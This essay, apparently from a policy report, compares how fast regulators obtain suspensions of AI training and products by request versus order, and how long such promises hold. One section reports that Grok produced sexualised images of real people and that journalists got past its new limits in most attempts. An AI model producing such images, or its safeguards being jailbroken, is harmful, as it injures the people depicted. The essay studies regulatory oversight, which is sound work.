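Wu considered speed the great advantage of threats over rules, and speed would matter a lot if a frontier model turned out to be dangerous. Data protection offers a fairly direct test. In the summer of 2024, regulators in Ireland and Britain asked Meta to hold off on training AI on its users' posts, and Brazil's regulator ordered it to stop doing much the same thing.

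"Faster" can mean two things. The *time to suspension* runs from the first known contact about the product, by a company, a complainant or the regulator, to the day the activity stops. The *length of suspension* runs from that day until the activity resumes. The regulator cares mostly about the time to suspension in an emergency, while the company cares more about the length.

### Europe asks Meta to wait

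Meta wanted to train its Llama models on what European adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. It told its lead EU regulator, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), about the plan in March 2024, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). From 22 May it sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails with a link to an objection form. The new privacy policy was due to take effect on 26 June.

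On 6 June noyb, a privacy group, announced complaints in 11 EU countries and asked regulators to use their urgency powers. Meta met the Data Protection Commission (DPC) on 13 June, according to the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024), and announced a delay the next day. *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024) welcomed "the decision by Meta to pause". Meta said in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024) that it was "disappointed by the request", especially because European regulators had known of the plan since March.

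Suspension therefore took between 75 and 105 days, depending on when in March Meta first wrote. The DPC spent most of that time reviewing the plan and raising concerns. Meta suspended the plan one day after the two sides met on 13 June. It had nothing to switch off, because the planned start was still 12 days away. The DPC has not explained why the pause came only in mid-June, but the complaints and the approaching start date probably hurried both sides.

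Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) also asked Meta to pause. The ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) says Meta had "responded to our request to pause and review" its plans. Meta gave the British request a smaller role, saying that the Irish request caused the delay and that the delay would "also" give it time to address the ICO's points.

### Brazil orders Meta to stop

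In Brazil the same kind of policy took effect on 26 June 2024. That day the consumer group Idec sent the country's data protection authority, the ANPD, a complaint titled *Utilização compulsória de dados de consumidores para treinamento de inteligência artificial* (2024). Six days later, on 2 July, the ANPD ordered Meta to suspend the processing immediately. A later note by the ANPD (2025) dates the complaint 26 July, but this must be an error, because Idec says the complaint led to the order.

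The ANPD could move this quickly because it used a *preventive measure*, which did not require a final finding that Meta had broken the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* explains that the regulator relied on potential violations and a risk of irreparable damage. Meta had notified Europeans by email and in its apps, but Brazilians could learn of the change only by visiting its privacy pages. They then needed eight steps to reach the objection form. The ANPD also thought Meta had not shown that training on children's data served the children's interests.

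The penalty for noncompliance was 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000 at the time, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*. Not complying for two months would have cost Meta roughly half a million dollars, which it could easily have afforded. Meta more likely complied because it wanted to keep a workable relationship with the regulator of a country with 102 million active Facebook users.

Complying with the order took longer than issuing it. Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider, or at least to give it more time to certify that it had stopped the processing. On 10 July the ANPD upheld the suspension but accepted that Meta could not fully confirm compliance within the original five working days, for technical reasons that the decision did not describe. Nobody outside Meta can say which day the processing ended. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is also unclear whether Meta had already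 trained on Brazilians' posts before the order, and what would happen to that data if it had.

Brazil acted in much less time, but Europe may have prevented more training. The European pause began before the planned training did, while the Brazilian order came six days after Meta's policy allowed training to start. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection warned users that nobody can simply reverse the training of a language model on personal data. When an activity is this hard to reverse, the time between its start and its suspension matters more than the time since the regulator first heard of it.

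### How the three suspensions ended

The ANPD lifted its order on 30 August, after 59 days, once Meta produced a compliance plan. Meta promised to notify users at least 30 days before the new processing began, to make it easier for users and non-users to object, and to replace identifying details in the data before training. The ANPD kept the ban for data from people under 18. According to Reuters' *Brazil* (2024), the notifications began on 3 September. If Meta kept to its plan, training on Brazilians' posts could not have resumed before about 3 October, 93 days after the order.

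In Britain, Meta announced on 13 September, 91 days after the pause, that it would go ahead. The ICO (2024) reported that Meta had made objecting simpler and given users longer to do it, but stressed that the regulator had "not provided regulatory approval". Open Rights Group's *ICO fails UK Meta users* shows that the group had asked for a legally binding order instead. Meta still had to inform British users before starting, so the British request and the Brazilian order probably kept posts out of training for about the same time, a little over three months.

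The pause in the rest of Europe lasted 347 days. In early September the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, for a formal opinion on AI models. The board's chair extended the usual eight-week deadline because the subject was complex, and the board adopted the opinion on 17 December, 186 days into the pause. The opinion set out general criteria and did not rule on Meta's plan. Meta then revised its proposal, the DPC collected comments from other regulators and made recommendations, and training began on 27 May 2025.

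By then Meta had agreed to clearer notices, an easier objection form that worked inside its apps, a longer notice period, and filters on the training data and the models' output. It also had to report to the DPC in October 2025 on how well these safeguards worked. These terms resemble those Brazil obtained in two months.

The use of a request explains at most part of the difference. The DPC wanted a common position for some 30 countries, while Brazil and Britain each decided for one. The hardest question was whether a company may rely on its own "legitimate interests" instead of users' consent to train AI on their posts. The ANPD left that question to an inspection that continued after the order ended, while the DPC tried to get guidance on it first.

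Still, the Brazilian procedure made it easier for Meta to end its suspension. Eight days after the order, the ANPD told the company it still needed a work plan with dates and gave it five more working days to supply one. The pause in Europe had no published end date or list of conditions. Meta could have resumed without breaching an order, but it would have risked provoking one, so it waited for the regulators to finish their discussion.

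### Attempts to stop the restart

Opponents of the 2025 restart used formal procedures that moved at very different speeds. On 12 May a German consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne for an interim ban. The court heard the case on 22 May and rejected it the next day, 11 days after the application.

The DPC had published its favourable statement the night before the hearing. Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, objected that the court gave too much weight to a one-page document that cited no provision of EU data protection law. Two people who attended told her the judges had said they would probably have to follow the DPC's assessment. If so, an informal negotiation in Dublin influenced how the Cologne court applied the law.

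Hamburg's regulator had its own urgency power. *Meta could be asked by Hamburg DPA to pause AI training* (Brandstätter, 2025) reported that the regulator had sent Meta a hearing letter, a first step towards suspending the training in Germany for up to three months. noyb's *Meta AI* (2025) described the urgency procedure as already under way. Hamburg dropped the plan on 27 May, citing the Cologne judgment and the need for a consistent European position, and Meta began training that day. Thomas Fuchs, the Hamburg commissioner, later told Computer Weekly that his office still believed the training should stop.

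A Dutch foundation applied to another German court on 27 June. The court took 46 days to dismiss the application as not urgent, and by then Meta had been training on the posts for 11 weeks. The ordinary complaint procedure was even slower. The DPC decided one of noyb's June 2024 complaints on 16 March 2026, about 21 months after noyb announced it, and noyb lists the case as lost. An interim order can be quicker than a negotiation, but a decision on the merits may come long after the training has finished.

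### Italy orders first and negotiates afterwards

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has issued urgent orders against several AI chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data through ChatGPT, with immediate effect. It objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting data to train its models, told people too little about this collection and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

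The Garante and OpenAI held talks by video on 5 April, and on 11 April the Garante published a list of conditions, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI added notices about training, a form for objecting to it and a step where users confirmed their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks. OpenAI had obeyed the order on access, though Italians could get around the block with software that hid their location, and the company kept offering the same models in other countries. The Garante left some requirements, such as a full age-verification system, for later.

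The bargaining in Rome was similar to that in Dublin and Seoul, except that an order kept the service offline during the talks. OpenAI therefore had an urgent reason to settle, and it had a list of the steps it needed to take to do so.

The DeepSeek order was faster and achieved less. On 28 January 2025 the Garante sent the company questions about its use of personal data and gave it 20 days to answer. The app disappeared from Italian app stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it, and on 30 January the Garante ordered it to block the chatbot. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had failed to address the Garante's concerns about its privacy policy. The website reportedly remained reachable from Italy after the order. The Garante had little to bargain with because DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, neither wanted to return to the Italian market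 nor accepted the Garante's authority.

### The timings compared

The table puts these cases beside the other suspensions in which both sides' moves are at least partly public. The days are calendar days.

| Case | Method | First known contact | Suspended | Days to suspension | Resumed | Days suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI training, EU | Request | March 2024 | 14 June 2024 | 75–105 | 27 May 2025 | 347 |
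| Meta's AI training, UK | Request | Unknown | 14 June 2024 | Unknown | Some weeks after 13 September 2024 | More than 91 |
| Meta's AI training, Brazil | Order | 26 June 2024 | 2 July 2024 (date of order) | 6 | Order lifted 30 August 2024 | 59; about 93 or more in practice |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Order | Unknown | 31 March 2023 | 1 from the order | 28 April 2023 | 28 |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Questions, then order | 28 January 2025 | App 29 January; order 30 January 2025 | 1 (app), 2 (order) | Unknown | Unknown |
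| DeepSeek, South Korea | Request | 31 January 2025 | 15 February 2025 | 15 | 28 April 2025 | 72 |
| DeepSeek, Berlin | Request, refused | May 2025 | Never | – | – | – |
| TikTok Lite rewards, EU | Threat of an order | April 2024; threat on 22 April | 24 April 2024 | 2 from the threat | Never | Permanent |
| Elevidys, US | Request, first refused | 18 July 2025 | 22 July 2025 | 4 | FDA recommended resuming on 28 July 2025 | 6 |
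| Fable 5, US | Demand, then order | 11 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 1 | 1 July 2026 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6, US | Request before launch | About late May 2026 | 26 June 2026 (limited preview) | About 30 | 9 July 2026 | 13 |

Every order came within a week of the first contact, in the cases where the date of that contact is known. The requests took between four days and about three and a half months. On these figures an order looks faster, the opposite of what one would expect from Wu's argument.

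But these are all emergency orders. A regulator whose formal procedure takes a year has a strong reason to ask instead, so most slow orders are never issued and don't appear in the table. The FDA's procedure for withdrawing a drug is slow, so a request that succeeded in four days was much faster than the realistic alternative, even though Brazil's regulator could have issued an order in about the same time.

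The length of suspension shows no clear pattern either. Among the suspensions that ended, both the shortest and the longest followed requests, and those that followed orders lasted between 19 and 59 days. TikTok permanently withdrew its rewards after the threat of an order. The length seems to have depended more on what the regulator needed to find out than on the method it used. The FDA had to review one death, whereas the DPC wanted regulators across Europe to agree on how data protection law applies to AI models.

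### Requests that leave no record

Eleven cases are too few for statistical analysis and are not a random sample. Regulators normally publish orders, but when a company quietly refuses a request and the regulator gives up, neither has much reason to announce it. Berlin's failed request to DeepSeek is known because the regulator then reported the app to Apple and Google. The table therefore probably makes requests look more successful than they are.

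Some cases count as both fast orders and failed requests. The table lists Fable 5 as an order that took one day, but it was also a demand that failed within hours.

Quiet successes are also missing from the record. On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) announced that several technology companies had dropped plans to train AI models on people's private messages. The companies had intended to collect the data through AI agents connected to users' email and messaging accounts. The DPC said it had been engaging with them "in recent weeks" and had secured clear commitments, but it did not name them or say when it first raised its concerns. This may be one of the quickest and most valuable negotiated suspensions on record, but outsiders cannot calculate either of its timings or check whether each company is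 keeping its commitments.

The date of first contact is a further weakness. After the British pause, someone made a freedom of information request for the ICO's correspondence with Meta and the minutes of their meetings. The ICO (2024) refused, arguing that companies would be less willing to work with it if it routinely disclosed such exchanges. It had published its letters to OpenAI and Google about generative AI, but said that no equivalent letter to Meta existed because Meta had made contact first.

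That argument has some force, since a company may speak more freely about an unfinished product in private. But the ICO could have released the date of first contact without revealing anything Meta had told it in confidence. When regulators withhold that date, the time to suspension tends to look shorter than it was, because outsiders can count only from the first contact made public.

### What determines the speed

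The Brazilian and Italian cases suggest that a regulator that can issue urgent orders gains little time by asking for a suspension instead. Both regulators could act on a suspicion, and did so within days. South Korea's regulator had to establish a violation before it could order a halt, so its request to DeepSeek saved time. A request should therefore be compared with the fastest order that the particular regulator could lawfully issue.

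Regulators do not always use their urgency powers. In June 2024, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection pointed out that Ireland could suspend or prohibit Meta's processing across the EU. A year later, Hamburg itself could have acted in Germany. Both held back, partly to preserve a common European position. Whether it makes a request or issues an order, an authority that can decide alone will usually move faster than one that needs others to agree.

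Whether the product has launched also matters. Before launch, a company can comply almost at once, because it gives up less by postponing a product than by withdrawing it and has no users to cut off. The planned launch date sets a deadline for the talks. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary system that uses this advantage, in which companies discuss AI products with the regulator before they start processing personal data. Early contact makes the time to suspension look long, as it did with Meta, even though there may be nobody exposed to the risk in the meantime. The system works only if companies tell the regulator about their plans. The ANPD apparently learned of Meta's Brazilian policy from a complaint on the day the policy took effect.

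For frontier models, the answer would therefore differ between Washington and Brussels. In Washington, an export-control letter takes effect the same day, so a request would save hours at most, although it would avoid a dispute over the letter's legal basis. The European Commission needs a provisional finding of infringement before it can order interim measures. If a new danger appeared before the Commission had the evidence for that finding, a request would probably be its fastest option.

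## Does a negotiated suspension hold?

A company that stops within days can restart just as quickly. It may change its mind, or a court may set the agreement aside. The suspension may also weaken once journalists and officials turn to other matters. Most of the evidence comes from data protection and competition law, much of it from the Irish regulator's dealings with the social network X.

### X's promise to the Irish High Court

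In May 2024, X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The DPC, the lead EU regulator for both X and Meta, asked X to stop, or at least to postpone the next version of Grok. The DPC claimed in court that X refused (*High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved*, The Irish Times, 2024). Meta had agreed to a similar request in June 2024.

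The DPC then used section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 for the first time. The section lets it ask the High Court, in urgent cases, to order a company to suspend, restrict or stop its use of personal data. The DPC filed its case on 6 August, Euronews (2024) reported, and Ms Justice Leonie Reynolds heard it two days later. X's lawyers called the proposed orders "draconian", said they could prevent X from running its service in Europe at all, and asked for time to prepare a full answer.

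The judge was reluctant to adjourn the case. X had let users object from the start by making their accounts private or contacting the company, but it had not added a dedicated opt-out until mid-July, and some users did not get the option even then because of what X called "a technical mistake". In remarks that the Data Protection Commission (2024) later published, the judge said she was satisfied that the matter was urgent. According to The Journal's *X gives undertaking to High Court to temporarily cease processing data*, she told X that she would adjourn only if it first gave an undertaking.

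X gave an undertaking that day. It promised that from 10:30 the next morning it would stop training Grok on the European posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September it made the promise permanent. Its lawyer told the court that X had already deleted the data, and the judge struck out the case with the consent of the Data Protection Commission (DPC). The DPC's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) called the first undertaking an "agreement", though X gave it two days after the DPC sued, while a judge was waiting for it.

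An undertaking to a court is about the strongest promise a company can make. If X used those posts again, the DPC could ask the court to punish it for contempt without first proving that the training had broken data protection law. There is no public sign that X has broken the undertaking, but outsiders have to take the deletion on trust. X's own lawyer said the data was gone, and Max Schrems of noyb complained in Neowin's *NOYB hits X with nine GDPR complaints for bad AI training practices* that the court documents were not public.

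The promise was also much narrower than the order the DPC had asked for, which could have covered X users' personal data generally and any AI system X used. The undertaking covered one batch of posts. It did not mention posts that X might use later, and no reported term required anyone to withdraw or retrain a model already trained on the batch. The DPC had told the court it was worried about the next version of Grok, due that month and allegedly trained on Europeans' data. xAI released Grok-2 on 13 August, five days after the hearing. X's lawyer had said that less than 0.001% of European users' public posts had gone into training so far. If that figure is right, X lost very little by giving up the batch.

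Schrems also accused the DPC of arguing over safeguards and avoiding the question of whether the training was legal. That seems too harsh, because according to The Irish Times the DPC did claim that X was breaking the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The case ended before a judge had to decide. The DPC returned to the question in April 2025, when it announced an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2025). X answered several rounds of questions, but the DPC was still gathering information at the end of the year, according to the *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). By then, almost 16 months after X made its promise permanent, the DPC had not ruled on the practice that had led to the promise.

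### An order, then a promise: Worldcoin in Spain

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, reversed this sequence and began with an order. It had received complaints about Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman that scans people's irises to prove that they are human and have not signed up before. The complaints said that Worldcoin told people too little, scanned minors and did not let people withdraw their consent. The AEPD's *The Agency orders a precautionary measure* (2024) announced on 6 March that the company behind Worldcoin, Tools for Humanity, had to stop collecting data in Spain and block what it already had. Tools for Humanity went to court at once. Within days Spain's National Court let the order stand, ruling that protecting personal data outweighed the company's commercial interests, as JURIST's *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency's decision to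 temporarily halt Worldcoin* (2024) reported.

The AEPD had a different problem, because its order expired before the lead authority, Bavaria's BayLDA, had finished its investigation. The AEPD had used the GDPR's urgency procedure, which lets a national regulator that is not the company's lead authority act alone for at most three months. When the order ran out, Tools for Humanity made what the AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain* (2024) called a legally binding commitment to stay out of Spain until the end of the year or, if applicable, until the BayLDA reached a final decision. The AEPD kept its power to take further measures if the company broke the commitment.

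The negotiated promise lasted about twice as long as the order, which the AEPD could not have extended on its own authority. The company had reasons to agree, since it had already lost in court and reopening in June would have meant a new dispute in Spain while the Bavarian authority was still deciding its case.

The BayLDA (2024) announced its decision on 19 December. According to the text published by the European Data Protection Board (2025), the BayLDA reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes, the digital patterns derived from the scans, as plain text in a database for almost ten months. It also ordered the foundation to erase codes collected since July 2023, once the decision became final. The promise to Spain had now ended, with no known breach of it. A breach would have been hard to hide because Worldcoin's scanning sites are physical places open to the public.

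Tools for Humanity stayed away for about another year, though neither the order nor the promise required it. The company may have been waiting until it had rebuilt its system to meet the regulators' objections. In January 2026 it told the AEPD that it would reopen the following month in Barcelona. Its message, quoted in AEPD (2026), listed several changes, including a way to check identity without transferring or storing sensitive biometric data. The AEPD responded with a formal warning that the new plans might break the GDPR. The warning carried no penalty (PPC Land, *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks*). Because the old promise no longer applied, the AEPD had to start again with one of its weakest powers.

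Regulators can change their minds too. US banking regulators sent banks letters asking them to hold off on cryptocurrency business, and a new administration reversed that policy. A court undertaking or a published decision at least makes such a reversal visible.

### How commitments fare in the EU's courts

The European Commission can make a company's promise binding in competition cases, much as it did with TikTok under the DSA. Three judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show how well such a promise withstands legal challenges.

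Alrosa, a Russian diamond producer, agreed in 2001 to sell De Beers, the market leader, $800 million worth of rough diamonds a year for five years. The European Commission thought this would strengthen De Beers' hold on the market. The two companies offered to reduce the sales gradually. After other firms criticised the offer, De Beers alone promised to stop buying from Alrosa altogether from 2009, and the Commission made that promise binding in 2006. Alrosa, which stood to lose a major customer, sued, and a lower EU court agreed that a complete ban was disproportionate.

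In 2010 the Court of Justice reversed that ruling. It held that when companies offer commitments, the Commission has to check only that the commitments meet its concerns and that the companies have not offered milder ones that would work as well. Judges should step in only if the Commission has made a manifest error. The court reasoned that companies offering commitments knowingly accept that these may go further than anything the Commission could have imposed. A developer that regretted a binding promise to withdraw a model would therefore be unlikely to escape it by arguing that the promise went too far.

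The *Gasorba* judgment of 2017 concerned a Spanish petrol station tied to the oil company Repsol for 25 years. In 2006 Repsol had satisfied the Commission by promising, among other things, to let stations buy their way out of such long contracts. The station's operators asked a Spanish court to declare their contract void from the start and award them compensation, and Repsol replied that the Commission had already dealt with the matter. The Court of Justice held that national courts could still examine the contracts, because the Commission had never ruled that they were lawful, and should treat the Commission's preliminary concerns as some evidence against the contracts.

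*Gasorba* leaves the suspension itself intact, since it allows other authorities to go further than the commitment. But it makes offering a suspension less attractive, because a developer that withdraws a model in the hope of resolving an incident could still be sued over the same conduct, with the Commission's concerns used as evidence.

A negotiated commitment can be annulled because of its effect on third parties, as happened in a case brought by the French broadcaster Canal+. In 2016 the film studio Paramount promised the Commission that for five years it would stop honouring contract clauses that kept broadcasters from selling across borders. The Commission made this promise binding, although it had raised formal objections only to Paramount's contracts with the British broadcaster Sky. Canal+ had not agreed to the promise, but it lost much of the protection that its own contract with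 Paramount gave its exclusive rights in France. In 2020 the Court of Justice annulled the decision. It held that the Commission had to weigh the effect on third parties' contract rights before making the promise binding, and could not leave this to national courts, because they may not contradict a Commission decision.

The commitment procedures in the DSA and the AI Act resemble the one in competition law, so judges would probably start from the same principles. If the Commission made a frontier developer's promise to withdraw a model legally binding, one of the many businesses that build products on the developer's models could cite *Canal+* to challenge the decision. I doubt this would succeed against a well-documented safety risk, particularly since developers' contracts often let them retire a model. But the Commission would need to show that it had considered the customers, and officials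 could easily skip that step in an emergency.

The time these cases took matters more for AI than their outcomes. The Court of Justice annulled Paramount's commitment more than four years into its five-year term. De Beers' commitment had no legal force for almost three years between the two Alrosa judgments, and then regained it. A six-week suspension of a model would end long before any such ruling, so only a judge granting interim relief could lift it in time.

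An informal suspension is even harder to overturn in court, because there is usually no decision to annul. A customer who lost access could still sue the developer for breach of contract, and the developer would have a weaker defence than if it had received an order, since it could not argue that the law required it to suspend access.

### Grok's image editing after January 2026

Around the turn of 2026, X users found that Grok would undress people in photographs on request. It put women in transparent bikinis, and researchers said some images appeared to include children, according to PBS's *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*. Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January.

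X first limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop that account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such pictures in countries where they were illegal. These limits were a partial suspension at most, because the rest of Grok stayed online. X announced them on its own platform rather than committing to them in court, and no regulator made them binding.

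Nine Reuters reporters tested the limits almost immediately by uploading clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asking the Grok chatbot to alter them. They often added that the person had not agreed or would be humiliated. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was producing fewer such images than before.

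Even with those results, X may have kept a narrow promise about its public account while the same model did the same thing elsewhere. The reporters used a small number of prompts and were trying to get bad results, so their figures do not show how often ordinary users succeeded. Still, the limit failed on two thirds of deliberate attempts two weeks after the announcement, so it gave little protection to the people in the photographs.

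The limits did not satisfy European officials either. The European Commission opened formal proceedings under the DSA on 26 January. Three weeks later the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into the apparent creation and publication of sexualised images of Europeans, including children. Both investigations concern X's duties under existing law and do not depend on its January promise. X could not be fined simply for breaking that promise.

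The limits in this case were already failing at the height of the scandal, so it cannot show what happens to a promise once public attention is gone. X's conduct on training data is better evidence. In November 2026, more than two years after the High Court case, the DPC again asked X to stop training AI on certain personal data, this time information about other people that X had gathered through an AI agent called Grok Bot. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

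X had not broken its undertaking, which covered only the 2024 batch of posts. It had turned to a new data source that was open to a similar objection, and the DPC had to notice and ask again. This time X seems to have agreed without a court case. Perhaps it had learned that the DPC was willing to sue, though the new data may also have mattered less to it.

The commitments on private messages that the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced on 4 December will be a longer test of whether a negotiated suspension holds. The DPC mentioned no court undertaking, only further action "where necessary". But it stated plainly that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR, so a company that broke its commitments could hardly claim to have misunderstood the DPC's position.

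### What made the suspensions last

The table compares the cases above with Meta's European pause, which ended when Meta restarted with the DPC's acquiescence.

| Suspension | Form of the promise | Who could enforce it | When it would end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's 2024 batch of posts | Undertaking | The High Court, as contempt | Never | No known breach, but the next Grok came out on time |
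| Worldcoin in Spain | Order for three months, then a binding commitment | The AEPD and the BayLDA | End of 2024 or the Bavarian decision | Held to the end, and the company stayed away longer |
| Meta's AI training in the EU | Public announcement | Nobody directly | No published condition | Held for 347 days |
| Grok's image limits | Public announcement | Nobody directly | No published condition | Testers got past them within days |
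| Grok Bot data | Confirmation by X | Nobody directly, as far as is known | No published condition | Too recent to judge |

Meta's pause lasted almost a year without a court or a binding text, so legal force is not always necessary. Meta wanted the DPC's support for its eventual launch and would have lost it by restarting early. X had refused the DPC's first request and had no such reason to wait, so its suspension depended on the court. A regulator can reasonably rely on a non-binding promise while the company still wants something from it. It needs an enforceable promise before that changes, because afterwards the company has less reason to sign one.

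Whether a suspension holds also depends on what the company promises to stop. Meta could keep its promise by not starting a training run. X had to make a filter work against users who were trying to defeat it, which can fail even if the company is sincere. Frontier developers face the same difficulty. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours, but it could not guarantee that the model's safeguards would withstand every jailbreak. If the danger is serious, a regulator should prefer a complete halt to a promise that the model will refuse certain requests, at least until somebody independent has tested the refusals.

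Written terms restrain a company only in what they cover. The undertaking bound X firmly on a point that required it to give up little, and left it free to release the next model. Officials negotiating in a hurry are likely to define the problem as it looks that week, as one set of posts or one version of a model, and the company has good reason not to object.

Monitoring was easiest where the public could do it. Anyone could see whether Worldcoin had reopened in Spain, and nine journalists could test Grok with their own photographs. Nobody outside X can tell whether it deleted the posts. A promise like that probably needs regular inspection as well as a penalty, as Starling Bank's breach suggests.

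The Spanish commitment is the most useful model for an end condition. It tied Worldcoin's return to the result of an investigation and named a date, so the company knew it would not have to wait indefinitely. An equivalent commitment for an AI model would tie its return to the result of a named safety test and set a date by which the regulator must finish the test or issue an order. A date alone would let a developer wait out the suspension without fixing anything.

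## Who answers for a suspension that nobody ordered?

Anyone could read Worldcoin's commitment to Spain and see when it would end. Many suspensions made under pressure leave much less of a public record. The regulator can say it never ordered the suspension, and the company can say it had little choice, so customers who lose a product may find nobody willing to defend the decision.

Formal orders usually come with protections against this. Those protections suggest five tests for a suspension that nobody ordered:

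1. **A named decision-maker.** An identifiable official or body takes responsibility for the request.
2. **Published reasons.** Outsiders can read why the regulator asked, apart from details that would help attackers.
3. **A hearing for those affected.** The people who bear the cost can put their case, even if the regulator dealt with somebody else.
4. **Review by a court.** A judge can decide whether officials were entitled to make the request.
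5. **An end date.** The suspension lapses on a known day, or once the company meets a stated condition, unless the regulator renews it.

A regulator in a hurry cannot do all of this in advance, but it can name itself immediately and supply most of the rest within days of the suspension. A request that passed every test could still be a mistake, but someone would be able to notice and correct it.

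### The pause letters to 24 banks

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at American banks and supervises many of the smaller ones. In April 2022 it asked every bank it supervised to report any current or planned crypto business, and promised feedback "in a timely manner". By January 2023 it knew of 96 banks that were engaged in crypto business or interested in it.

Between March 2022 and May 2023 the FDIC also sent some banks what the industry now calls pause letters. *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023), a report by the agency's Office of Inspector General, quotes several versions. The FDIC told some banks to send more information before they launched a crypto product. It told others to "pause all crypto asset-related activities", or not to go ahead with any they were planning. The letters were not formal orders, but the FDIC inspects these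 banks regularly and can open proceedings over unsafe practices, so ignoring a letter would have been a considerable risk.

The FDIC had good reasons to be cautious. The market value of all crypto assets fell from about $3 trillion in November 2021 to $1.2 trillion in April 2023. One crypto company that went bankrupt in 2022 had falsely told customers for over a year that the FDIC insured their money. When a bank fails, the FDIC has to pay the insured depositors and sell the bank's remaining assets, and its staff were still working out how to value and sell crypto. The FDIC said it wanted to assess the risks to banks, consumers and financial stability before giving banks its views.

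The FDIC supervised Signature Bank, which held large deposits from crypto companies and failed after a run in March 2023. The failure supports caution about crypto in general more than it supports these letters. The letters dealt with crypto products that banks wanted to offer, not ordinary accounts for crypto companies, according to a news summary in Law360's *History Associates Incorporated v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation*.

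The inspector general criticised how the FDIC ran the pauses but did not call them unjustified. The FDIC had set no time limit for its reviews, had never defined what would end one, and had not yet estimated how serious the risks were. When one bank asked it to approve a plan, the FDIC replied that its procedure "does not provide for the issuance of an FDIC non-objection", and asked the bank not to proceed until it received feedback. The bank was therefore waiting for a reply that might never amount to permission. The FDIC accepted both of the inspector general's recommendations and promised to carry them out by 30 January 2024.

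It is hard to say how long banks typically waited for feedback, because FDIC managers had the relevant numbers removed from the public version of the inspector general's report. Some banks still had none in August 2023, roughly three to 17 months after their letters arrived. In one letter, dated 21 October 2022 and later released with redactions (FDIC, 2025), the FDIC was responding to a partnership that the bank's managers had presented to FDIC staff on 6 May 2021.

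The letters became public only through a lawsuit. In June 2024 History Associates, a research firm working for the crypto exchange Coinbase, sued for copies under the Freedom of Information Act. Orrick's *Lawsuit reveals crypto “Pause Letters” issued by FDIC* (2024) reports that the FDIC released 23 heavily redacted letters on 6 December. Judge Ana Reyes looked at four of the originals and wrote that the FDIC could not "blanket redact everything that is not an article or preposition", according to the court docket Coinbase posted online. The FDIC released fuller versions on 3 January 2025.

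After Donald Trump returned to office that month, Travis Hill, a critic of the FDIC's crypto policy, became its acting chairman. On 5 February, two days before a court deadline, he released 175 more documents. The count was then 25 letters to 24 banks. Hill said the documents showed "multi-month periods of silence" and that "the vast majority of banks simply stopped trying" (FDIC, 2025). He wanted to replace the policy he was describing, so his summary is not neutral, but the inspector general had found the same lack of an end point under the previous leadership. In March 2025 the FDIC withdrew its 2022 notice and told banks they could engage in permitted crypto activities without its prior approval.

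So the pauses ended because the government changed, and nobody had to show that the activities had become safer. A pause on a dangerous AI model could end the same way if officials never wrote down what the developer had to fix.

Secrecy also made it harder for the FDIC to defend itself. Coinbase's chief legal officer, Grewal (2025), told Congress that the agency had obscured its campaign in January 2023 by joining a statement that banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any type of customer. The accusation probably goes too far, because the statement was about customers and the letters were about the banks' own products. But the FDIC could not easily prove that difference while the letters were secret. After the releases, the House Oversight Committee (2025) was still asking for unredacted copies.

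Bank supervisors have good reason to keep their concerns confidential, since news that a regulator is worried about a bank can start a run. The FDIC eventually addressed that risk by publishing the letters without the banks' names, which it could have done in 2022.

A formal order would have done much better on the five tests. To issue an ordinary cease-and-desist order, the FDIC must serve a notice of charges and offer a hearing, normally within 60 days. The bank can appeal to a federal court, and the FDIC must generally publish the final order. But the FDIC would also have had to show an unsafe practice or a breach of the law, and it did not yet understand the business well enough to do that.

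### Apple takes down ICEBlock

The banks received the letters themselves, but Joshua Aaron, who made the iPhone app ICEBlock, was not part of the conversation that led to its removal. His app let people report where they had seen officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). On 2 October 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, said, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", and added that Apple had done so. Aaron's lawyers quote her in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Amended Complaint* (2026).

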